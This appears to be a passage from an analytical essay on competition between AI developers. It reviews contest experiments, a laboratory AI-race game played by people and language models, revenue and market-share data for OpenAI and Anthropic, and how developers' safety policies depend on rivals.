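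The cost of effort also matters. Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy (2014), in *Overbidding and overspreading in rent-seeking experiments*, compared awarding the prize by lottery with sharing it, and a constant cost per unit of effort with a rising one. They set the payoffs so that the equilibrium effort was the same in every case. Sharing the prize brought average effort closer to equilibrium and made effort vary less, and rising costs strengthened both effects. AI developers probably face rising costs too, at least in the short run.

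Experience seems to reduce overbidding. Chowdhury and Marini (2024), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, reanalysed the 30 studies in Sheremeta's review. They estimated that overbidding is 45 percentage points higher when people play only once than when they play repeatedly against changing opponents. This estimate is tentative because Sheremeta found no significant difference with the same data and all seven one-off results came from the United States. Chowdhury and Marini also acknowledge that their method falls short of best practice for combining studies.

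The experiments showed no sign that people spend less when they keep meeting the same opponent. This is modest evidence that repeated competition does not produce restraint by itself. However, if players know which round is last, theory predicts no restraint anyway.

### An AI race in the laboratory

None of these contests let participants gain an advantage by taking a dangerous shortcut. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes a game that does. Each player acts as a company, the players share a market in each round, and the leader receives a final prize. The researchers analysed the choices of 338 people recruited through the website Prolific.

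The final prize was worth £2. Participants also received a fixed £2 for about 20 minutes, and could earn up to £5 in bonuses from the race and a short gambling task. They saw their own and their rival's previous choice, earnings, risk and progress. A setback could wipe out only a participant's own earnings from the race.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered a prediction that people would be more careful when the maximum risk of a setback was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They found almost no difference. They later added a third group with a maximum risk of 10 percent. The table covers choices from the second round onwards.

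| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Participants from South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 69% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 23% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 43% |

People in the 10 percent group chose unsafe development about 8 percentage points more often. The difference is barely significant, and the group played later and included many more South Africans. The effect of the maximum risk is not significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

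With a maximum risk of 90 percent, two participants who always chose unsafe development for nine rounds would earn an average of 14 pence each from the race, compared with £1.18 each for two who always chose safe development. But a participant who always chose safe development against a rival who always chose unsafe development would earn only 11 pence. Distrust could therefore keep both participants choosing unsafe development even if they understood the danger.

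People's choices depended most clearly on what their rival had just done. In a regression without interactions between the variables, a player's odds of choosing unsafely were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. That would raise a 50 percent chance of an unsafe choice to about 70 percent.

The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both participants had just chosen safe development, being one step further behind would raise a 50 percent chance of an unsafe choice to about 57 percent. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048) and is no longer significant if the regression leaves out each participant's first choice (p = 0.113). After a participant's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect of being behind disappears or reverses.

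Each unsafe choice also moves a participant further forward in the race, so people who often choose unsafe development tend to be ahead. This makes it hard to isolate the effect of position on their choices. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their registered predictions had failed. The findings are compatible with the theory that participants who are behind take more risks, but they support it only weakly.

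Every participant faced a rival and could win the same prize, so the experiment cannot show how much unsafe behaviour came from competition. It also cannot separate the effect of the final prize from that of market share. A race that divided the final prize in proportion to progress would be a useful comparison. A participant who was always unsafe against an always-safe rival would then get £1.20 of the £2, instead of all of it.

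### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had language models play the race and compared their choices with people's. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5 33 percent, while three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

The models also responded differently to risk. The next table shows unsafe choices by five of them, with 20 players for each model at each level of risk.

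| Maximum risk | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 83.8% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe development about as often as people did, but its choices followed a different pattern. The rival's previous choice was the best predictor of what a person would choose next, but one of the weakest predictors of what GPT-5.4-nano would choose. Claude Opus 5's behaviour changed abruptly with the level of risk. It chose unsafe development almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

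People also varied more than most of the models did. A computer program sorted the first five rounds of each player's race into eleven common patterns, leaving 13 percent of players unsorted. People's races included all eleven patterns, but every race by Claude Opus 5 followed one of only two patterns.

Instructions strongly affected the models' choices. Pham and colleagues described each company's executive to the model as having one of six levels of willingness to take risks. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, willingness to take risks in the gambling task had almost no correlation with unsafe choices in the race (−0.015).

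Adding rivals had no consistent effect on the two models that played in larger groups. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84, 87 and 84 percent. Each extra player also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of competition.

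Some of these choices may reflect poor understanding of the game. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test to one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It was correct 97 percent of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22 percent when updating the state of the race and 17 percent when calculating expected payoffs. They did not give this test to the seven models they compared with people. Language models are therefore a doubtful substitute for human participants in experiments about AI races.

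### From students to companies

Small stakes can exaggerate non-monetary motives. If a student gets 75 cents' worth of pleasure from winning, that pleasure can raise spending on a $2.50 prize by 30 percent, but it would make no visible difference in a $10 billion market. Executives may value winning far more than students do, because their reputations and careers depend on it. The experiments cannot show whether the value people place on winning grows in proportion to the money at stake.

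Companies will probably stay closer to the equilibrium than students do. Boards and finance departments should catch some of the mistakes that students make. A company that keeps overspending will also run out of money unless investors rescue it, whereas the students received a fresh budget every round.

Other differences could make developers overbid more than students do. A student can learn from 20 rounds in one session, but a developer makes few decisions as large as whether to build its next data centre, so the higher overbidding in one-off contests may be more relevant. Founders of AI companies have also chosen to compete, and if overconfidence encourages entry, they may be more overconfident than the average student.

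Plentiful funding may also affect overbidding. Chowdhury and Marini's estimates imply that overbidding rises with players' budgets until the budgets reach about 1.4 times the prize, then falls. Players in the laboratory compete with the experimenter's money, much as a developer competes with its investors' money. But investors can demand an explanation or refuse to provide more, so a large investment round is not the same as a large laboratory budget.

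The AI race experiment leaves out even more of a company's situation. Its participants had no regulators, employees or reputation to consider, and they could not harm the public. Those omissions could make people more reckless than a real company. But the main reason to expect companies to take too few precautions is that some of the harm falls on others, and the experiment left that out too. The percentage of unsafe choices is therefore not an estimate of how often AI developers would cut corners.

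American poultry processors use contests to encourage their suppliers to cut costs. One company replaced rank-order contests with proportional payments in 1984, and a study by Zheng and Vukina, cited by Cason and colleagues, estimated that the change improved suppliers' performance. So sharing a reward does not necessarily make businesses compete less hard. For AI developers, harder competition could mean better models, less time for testing, or both.

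## How steeply payoffs rise for actual AI developers

OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and Anthropic about $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). In a true winner-take-all race, one of them would have earned nothing. But the contest could still be steep, because even at a high m the runner-up can do well if its models are nearly as good as the leader's.

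### Revenue at the top

The two companies count revenue differently. Anthropic includes what customers pay for its models through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of sales in some of these channels, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains in *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). Anthropic's lead may therefore be smaller than it looks, and changes over time are more informative than the gap between the companies. In the table, Anthropic's 2025 figure comes from Fortune's November 2026 report on the company's securities filing. Anthropic's figure for the second quarter of 2026 and OpenAI's for 2025 are calculated from reported growth rates.

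| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | $3.8 billion | 27% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion | 63% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion | 63% |

Anthropic's market share more than doubled within a year, so shares can change quickly. It then barely changed in the third quarter, even though OpenAI released competitive models and cut prices aggressively. Both companies' revenue grew by nearly half.

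In November, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was aiming for $1.4 trillion in its stock market listing. Similar valuations make sense if investors expect the two companies to share the market, but also if investors see a lottery contest in which each has a similar chance of winning everything.

OpenAI's operating loss for the quarter was $10.9 billion, so it spent about $2 for every $1 it earned. Either its investors expect a much larger prize later, or the company is overspending, as student participants do in contest experiments. That prize could be a bigger market to share or a decisive lead over everyone else.

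### What happens when a new model arrives

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a service through which software developers buy access to hundreds of models. They measured use in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process and companies charge for. On OpenRouter in 2025, the leading company usually had 25 to 50 percent of tokens, and the second had 15 to 30 percent. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point. None of the ten most-used models in December had been available in February.

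Competition is steeper for particular tasks than in these totals. In programming, use was about as concentrated as in a market with two or three equal companies. Individual customers also tend to favor one model. About half of the firms on Azure used only one model in a given month, and most of the others put more than 90 percent of their use into one. Revenue is divided among developers largely because customers favor different models. If one model became the best for every task, the same customers could give its developer a much larger share of the revenue.

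New models had very different effects on the use of existing ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost token for token and had little effect on other companies' models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models, mostly attracted new use.

xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gained a large market share at Google's and Anthropic's expense, yet Demirer and colleagues saw no immediate drop in the use of rival models. Both can be true in a growing market, where a company can lose share without losing sales. Much of the effect of a new release was therefore to enlarge the market.

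The Claude result suggests that Anthropic would have lost little to its rivals by delaying the new model for a month, since most of its users would have stayed with the old one. But the data cover only about 20 days after the release, and customers might have gradually left over several months without a new model. The comparison also assumes that nothing else affected demand at the same time. Demirer and colleagues note that the ideal experiment would give randomly chosen users access to a new model.

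### Customers spend more steeply than they use

Token shares alone make the market seem less decisive than it is. The software company Vercel runs a gateway that connects businesses' applications to AI models. In July 2026, Anthropic received 65 percent of spending through the gateway for 30 percent of the tokens, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). Its average price per token was 4.4 times the average for all other developers.

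By contrast, Vercel found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, processed 29 percent of the gateway's tokens in June but received less than 4 percent of spending. Nagle and Yue (2025) found a similar pattern on OpenRouter, where closed models processed 80 percent of tokens at about six times the price of open ones. Those figures imply that closed models received about 96 percent of spending.

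Not all customers want the best model. In data from Demirer and colleagues, programmers used much more capable models on average than people who wanted translations. Once a model translates well enough, a better one adds little, so m is probably low for that task. But most revenue seems to come from customers who value capability more.

Some of those customers may be becoming less willing to pay for the best models. Data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending, show that the most advanced models' share of use fell from about 53 percent in early August to 45 percent by September (Fortune, 2026). The price businesses paid per token had fallen 41 percent since March. The top 1 percent of spenders, who account for about 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10 percent in August. Because revenue is so concentrated,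 market share could shift noticeably if a few large customers changed supplier.

### Evidence from price cuts

A price cut gives customers more capability per dollar, so their response is indirect evidence about m. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity, the percentage change in use when the price rises by 1 percent. If customers judged models only by capability per dollar, the elasticity for a developer with a small market share would be close to −m.

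Demirer and colleagues estimated a price elasticity of demand of −1.11. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk 2026), a student thesis at New York University, estimated −0.78. A 10 percent price cut would raise use by about 12 percent and revenue by 1 percent under the first estimate, but would raise use by about 9 percent and lower revenue by 2 percent under the second.

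The estimate by Demirer and colleagues does not show that m is about 1. They compared companies that host the same open model, so their estimate does not measure competition between AI developers. In addition, customers who care a lot about capability and little about price would have a low price elasticity even if they switched immediately to a better model.

Developers rarely change a model's price after its release, so to get enough price variation, Lisk grouped 53 models into 20 products by company and type, such as flagship or budget models. A group's average price can change when customers switch between models within it, even if no developer changes a price. Lisk also had to assume how much demand lies outside OpenRouter. Changing that assumption from half to a third of the market moved the elasticity from −0.78 to −1.10.

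A more robust result of Lisk's is that when a product's price changes, a typical product in the same group (open or closed) gains or loses about 15 times as much demand as a typical product in the other group. This contradicts an axiom behind both the ratio and difference forms, which says that when a developer leaves, the others' shares stay in the same proportion to each other. A closed developer that falls behind probably loses most of its customers to other closed developers.

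An elasticity between 0 and −1 also means a company could raise its revenue by charging more. Lisk suggests that developers may keep prices low to attract users who will find it hard to switch later. If so, developers already act as if market share carries over to their next models.

A promotion from 27 July to 14 August 2026 produced larger changes. OpenAI discounted two new models on OpenRouter, cutting the price of Terra by 60 percent and Luna by 90 percent for most of that time. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use rose to 5.6 times its earlier level for Terra and 13.8 times for Luna, while use of Sol, a related model with no discount, rose by 11 percent. At the discounted prices, spending would have roughly doubled on Terra and risen by about 40 percent on Luna.

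The two models' share of tokens rose from 0.7 to 7.8 percent, and about three quarters of that gain came from other companies' share. Most rivals, though not Anthropic, still processed more tokens than before. The models had been available for less than three weeks when the promotion began, so some of their growth would have happened without it. About 32 percent of customers who used them during the promotion used them again in the six days after it ended, but six days is too short to show whether those customers had switched.

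### Putting a number on decisiveness

In the ratio form, the ratio of two developers' revenues equals the ratio of their capabilities raised to the power m. If both ratios were known, m would be

log(revenue ratio) / log(capability ratio)

The value of m depends on how model quality is measured. Anthropic's reported revenue is 1.7 times OpenAI's. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Anthropic's model answers 98 percent of test questions correctly and OpenAI's answers 96 percent. Anthropic's model is 2 percent better if quality is measured by correct answers, which makes m 26, but twice as good if it is measured by errors, which makes m 0.8. Demirer and colleagues similarly warn that a one-point gain on a benchmark index may be worth more at some levels than at others.

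Measuring a lead in months avoids this problem. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) notes that the best open model in August, GLM 5.2, scored about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had six months earlier. If open and closed models were two developers six months apart, Vercel's June figures would give a value of m per month in the difference form. The table converts each value to the ratio form, again assuming that models improve by 5 percent a month. The last column applies to two otherwise equal developers in a $10 billion market.

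| Basis for the estimate | m per month | Equivalent m in the ratio form | Yearly revenue lost by staying a month behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's baseline, for comparison | 0.075 | 1.5 | $0.19 billion |
| Open models have 29% of tokens | 0.15 | 3.1 | $0.37 billion |
| Open models have 4% of spending | 0.53 | 11 | $1.3 billion |

The true value for competition between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could lie outside this range. Open models are much cheaper, partly because many companies can host the same model and undercut each other. Low prices raise open models' share of tokens, which makes capability look less important than it is, but reduce their share of spending, which makes it look more important. Many customers also use open models that are more than six months behind, so the calculation may overstate the value of each month's lead.

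Several other factors make m hard to estimate:

- **Reverse causation:** higher revenue pays for more chips and researchers, so a company may have better models because it has more customers.
- **Limited capacity:** a leader that runs short of chips cannot serve everyone who wants its model, so its lead looks less valuable than it is.
- **Unusual customers:** OpenRouter handles just under 1 percent of the market, according to Nagle and Yue, and its users can switch models more easily than most businesses.

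Better evidence could come from a delay unrelated to demand, such as when a technical fault holds back a finished model. The market share that moved to rivals during the delay, and the share that returned afterwards, would show much of what a developer loses by spending an extra month on safety.

### Could one developer pull away?

Current revenue cannot show whether a decisive prize lies ahead. The most discussed possibility is that AI will speed up AI research, so that the developer with the best model improves fastest. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, that the core of the company's business plan is "closing the loop", meaning that AI systems improve their successors. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

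A limited version of the loop already exists. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 model helped cut the cost of serving customers by 20 percent and ran experiments that raised the efficiency of text generation by more than 15 percent. The company describes "a tighter feedback loop" in which better models find further savings sooner. These gains lower costs, but they are not evidence that OpenAI's lead over any competitor is growing.

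Suppose A is six months ahead of B when A's AI doubles the speed of A's research, and B gets the same boost once it reaches the same level. B gets there six months later, when A is a year of ordinary progress ahead. At m = 0.15 per month of ordinary progress, A's market share rises from 71 to 86 percent and stays there. If B never got the boost, A's share would reach 94 percent after a year and keep rising. So whether the advantage is decisive depends on how soon rivals can speed up too.

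Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that AI help does not count if it only offsets a slowdown from other causes. Neither test compares Anthropic with its rivals, so a model could cross the threshold without giving the company a decisive lead. Bengio and colleagues think AI progress could plausibly slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically through 2030.

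Money and chips could also turn a small lead into a large one. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. Few companies can match that. Demirer and colleagues counted only ten developers of closed models on OpenRouter, and the number did not change between April and December 2025. But OpenAI can raise money at a valuation close to Anthropic's, so access to capital seems to limit the number of leading developers without reducing it to one.

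Military advantage is important to governments, but it currently contributes little to developers' revenue. OpenAI's Pentagon contract is worth up to $200 million, about 2 percent of the company's revenue in one quarter. The payoff would be larger if a government that feared losing a war gave one developer chips, money and legal protection that it denied to the others. Anthropic's policy lists weapons development among the fields where automated research could rapidly upset the global balance of power.

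### Imitation and slow adoption

The main evidence against a decisive prize is how quickly rivals catch up. Open models lag by six months, and Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years. A developer that stopped improving would soon be selling something its customers could get elsewhere for almost nothing.

The leaders still earn most of the money despite imitation. DeepSeek's share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from under 1 percent to 17 percent in May 2026, but its share of spending stayed near 1 percent, Vercel found. Fast imitation makes any particular lead short-lived, which gives the leader a strong reason to keep improving its models.

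Businesses are also adopting AI slowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a US Census Bureau survey, found that 18 percent of American firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Of those, 57 percent used it in three or fewer areas of their business. *Firm Data on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) found much wider adoption, at 69 percent of firms, but executives reported little effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

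If most customers will choose a supplier years from now, a developer that leads for a few months cannot capture them all. But slow adoption does little to stop a developer from gaining a decisive lead through automated research, because the developer can use its own models internally before anyone else adopts them.

A hybrid payoff fits this evidence better than a pure share contest or a pure race. The smooth part, which rises with market share, is visible in companies' accounts, and spending data suggest that it is fairly steep. The size of the decisive part, which goes to the winner of the race, can still only be forecast.

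### What developers' own rules reveal

Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reports.

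Anthropic's current policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argues that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

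This reasoning claims that a developer loses influence by falling behind, and that pausing alone would remove little of the danger while others continue. The first claim depends on how steep the payoff is. The second holds in Polborn's model, where the least careful developer sets the risk, and it could justify dropping the pledge even if Anthropic would lose hardly any market share by pausing. Dropping the pledge is therefore weaker evidence of a steep payoff than it first appears.

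An appendix to the policy sets out how Anthropic will respond to its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Match or exceed their measures, and delay if necessary |
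| One competitor adopts a better precaution that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

In the first case, the commitment lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead." This follows the same logic as Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a developer that is far enough ahead can take precautions without losing the race. Anthropic makes no such commitment when developers are close together, which is when a steep payoff gives them the most to lose by taking precautions. However, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations.

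Other developers' safety rules have also depended on what rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI could do so only if it confirmed the release, announced the change, judged that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remained more protective than the rival. In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the framework's safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

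Critics object that such clauses let each company use the others as an excuse. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic abandoned a promise not to go ahead when that would be dangerous, and asks whether it broke its word. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, replies that making specific commitments was a mistake and that aspirational goals work better.

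The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that a November 2026 statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the abandoned pledge.

Companies have reasons to exaggerate the pressure they face. A developer that blames its rivals deflects criticism of its own choices, and one about to sell shares has a legal incentive to tell investors about every serious threat to its business. A developer's rules show which excuses for going ahead it wants to keep available, but not how much revenue it would lose by pausing.
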